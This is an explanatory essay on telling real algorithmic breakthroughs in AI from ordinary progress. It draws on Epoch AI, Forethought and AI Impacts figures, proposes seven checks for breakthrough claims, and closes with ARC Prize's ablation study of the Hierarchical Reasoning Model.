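A price cut has to be very large to stand out. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a tenfold price cut puts a company 4 to 13 months ahead of the trend. When DeepSeek halved its prices using sparse attention, it moved about one to four months ahead. Companies can also lower prices because they have cheaper chips or accept less profit, so a price cut alone is weak evidence of a new method.

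Even a large saving can come from many small ones. According to Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2's performance for $73, about 600 times less than the estimated $43,000 that OpenAI spent in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this saving breaks down into rough factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better text. Over seven years, the cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year on average. The 2019 cost is also uncertain. In 2024, Sevilla told AXRP that Karpathy had put it at about $100,000.

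It also matters whether the developer is leading or catching up. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, has almost the same index score as GPT-5, which came out eight and a half months earlier. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used about a seventh of the training compute. That reduction is fairly ordinary for a company that can learn from better models, since the lowest of the catch-up rates, 16-fold a year, would have cut the compute by a factor of about 7 in that time. It looks like a breakthrough when compared with software progress of threefold a year, which would have cut the compute by a factor of only about 2.2.

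### A steeper curve

An advance that helps more as training runs grow can look useless in a small test. Suppose its gain is 1.2 at 10²¹ FLOP and rises 1.9-fold with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's gain over the LSTM did. At 10²⁶ FLOP the gain would be about 30, so users of a large model could see a sudden improvement.

Scale-dependent algorithms become harder to overlook as computing power grows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical world in which no one had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM there, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one. An advance this large is therefore less likely to have gone unnoticed at the scales researchers already use, though one could still appear at larger scales.

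Gains can also shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a paper on data filtering in which removing poor text helped small training runs but eventually did harm at larger ones. A startup could therefore measure a real improvement in a small model and sell the technique to a large company that gets no benefit from it.

In the historical survey, faster growth often came with a jump. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After physicists found a new family of materials in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, according to AI Impacts. Grace made this count quickly and wanted someone to check it. If the pattern is real, a sudden improvement in chatbots would be a reason to expect faster progress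 afterward.

### A new ability

The clearest sign of a new ability is improvement on a test where larger models of the old kind had stopped improving. Reasoning models came close to this on hard maths problems, where giving GPT-4o many more attempts had hardly helped.

Even that advance looks gradual on a broad measure. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. On a graph, the line gets steeper without a clear step. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the speed-up to April 2024, five months before o1-preview, so either the estimated date is a little off or something else had already started to help.

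Broad measures hide a new ability because most of their tests don't require it. If a method raised the score on 5 tests out of 50 from zero to 80%, the overall average would rise by only 8 points, although the improvement would be huge for someone who needed what those five tests measure. A targeted test, such as EBR-bench's comparison of scores with and without practice, is better.

### What could hide a jump

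A company may give a new model to only a few customers, leaving people who use only the public chatbots with no direct sign of a change. Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws while the public had no access to it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other AI tools may have contributed, but a jump like this is the kind of evidence to look for when the public can't try a model.

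Rivals also catch up quickly. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best models anyone can download have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones. It also estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. If several companies release similar chatbots within a few months of a breakthrough, people may remember a good year for AI without knowing who made the advance.

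GPT-4 had much longer to make an impression, because it had the highest score on the capabilities index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days.

Part of the difference is probably that few companies could train a model like GPT-4 in 2023. Leads are also short when each new model is only slightly better than the last. If the best score rises by 14 points a year, a 2-point lead lasts about seven weeks, while a 14-point lead could last a year if nobody copied the model's method. A new model that stayed in front for most of a year today would therefore be strong evidence of a breakthrough.

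Epoch AI's count makes the newer leads look shorter than they were, because it treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and counts models from the same company separately. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 replaced it, but OpenAI's first reasoning models together led for 194 days. That is well short of GPT-4's record, but long for a lead that most of the public didn't notice.

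### Seven checks

Someone who claims a breakthrough is usually claiming both that the new model is better and that a particular idea made it better. A careful test of both claims would go roughly like this.

1. Train the old and new methods with the same compute and the same data. Giving both networks the same number of parameters isn't enough, because a network that runs its layers several times does more arithmetic with each parameter.
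2. Tune the old method as carefully as the new one. When Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, they searched for good learning rates for both and tried LSTMs with one and two layers. They also turned off dropout, a standard LSTM setting that made results worse on their data. With a lazier baseline, the Transformer would have looked better than it was.
3. Repeat the comparison with at least two sizes of training run, preferably a hundredfold apart. One size gives the gain, and a second shows whether it grows or shrinks.
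4. Take out the new parts one at a time, then all together. Researchers call this ablation. It is important to test the parts together because gains overlap. According to Forethought, the changes that turned an early Transformer into a modern one should have multiplied to a 3.5-fold gain but gave only 1.3-fold.
5. Test both models on questions that the developers haven't seen, ideally ones written after training ended.
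6. Have another group rebuild the model from the published code or description.
7. Ask people to compare the answers on their own tasks without knowing which model wrote them. If 57 out of 100 people prefer the new model, that could easily be chance, since the standard error is 5 points. With 570 out of 1,000, the standard error is 1.6 points and chance is a poor explanation.

A company can do all of this except the rebuilding. If it keeps its chatbot's methods secret, outsiders can usually run only the unseen questions and the blind comparison. Those tests can show that the chatbot is better, but outsiders can't tell whether the improvement came from a clever method or a bigger training run without knowing the training compute and some results from smaller models.

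### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, researchers at Sapient, a Singapore company, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters. They reported that it solved 41% of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and posts about it on X got more than 4 million views. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) checked the score and looked for its cause.

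HRM has two linked modules, which Sapient based on ideas about the brain. A slow module handles planning, and a fast one handles details. Together they produce a draft answer. HRM then either stops or feeds the draft back in to improve it, and ARC Prize calls this repeated refinement the outer loop. Sapient credited HRM's success to the hierarchy of slow and fast modules.

HRM's score mostly held up, falling from 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 32% on 100 hidden ones. With so few hidden puzzles, the standard error is almost 5 points, and the two sets may not be equally hard. ARC Prize considered the drop on the high side of normal, and would have expected a score of about 10% or less if HRM had just been overfitted to the public puzzles. But HRM solved only 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ARC Prize didn't count as meaningful progress.

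The explanation did much worse. ARC Prize changed one part of the system at a time and measured the effect on the public puzzles.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace HRM's network with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Comes within about 5 points of HRM |
| Allow one round of refinement instead of none | Rises by 13 points |
| Go from one pass through the outer loop to eight | Doubles |
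| Train only on the examples from the 400 test puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Use 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

So the hierarchy added little, and the 5-point gap probably overstates its contribution, because ARC Prize hadn't tuned the ordinary Transformer and HRM used more compute despite having the same number of parameters. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two networks performed about equally.

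The outer loop mattered much more, mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both answered in one pass. Training the model to correct its earlier answers seems to have improved its first answer.

The fourth row of the table shows that HRM learned most of what it needed from the puzzles it was tested on. It had trained on the solved examples that come with each puzzle. This was legitimate, because the answers it had to produce stayed hidden, but it means HRM had learned much less about solving puzzles in general than the headline score suggested.

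ARC Prize's work covers three of the seven checks: hidden puzzles, outside replication and ablation. The comparison of networks didn't use equal compute or a tuned baseline. None of the four main findings concerns larger models, so the tests don't show whether the hierarchy would help more at a larger size. Chatbot users couldn't do a blind comparison because HRM only produces grids.

Later work supports the main conclusion. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) cites two further studies that found the separate modules weren't the main reason for HRM's performance. It also describes changes that raised HRM's accuracy on very hard sudoku puzzles from 54.5% to 96.9%. The Tiny Recursive Model, a variant of HRM, also builds on repeated refinement, and the paper that introduced it won first prize in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

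HRM is a long way from being a chatbot. It gets each puzzle as an input grid and a label, without the solved examples, and must have learned during training which rule belongs to that label. It can't attempt a puzzle whose label wasn't in its training data. Sapient's researchers told ARC Prize that replacing the labels with solved examples would be a complex engineering problem, and that in earlier tests this had worked well only with larger collections of puzzles.
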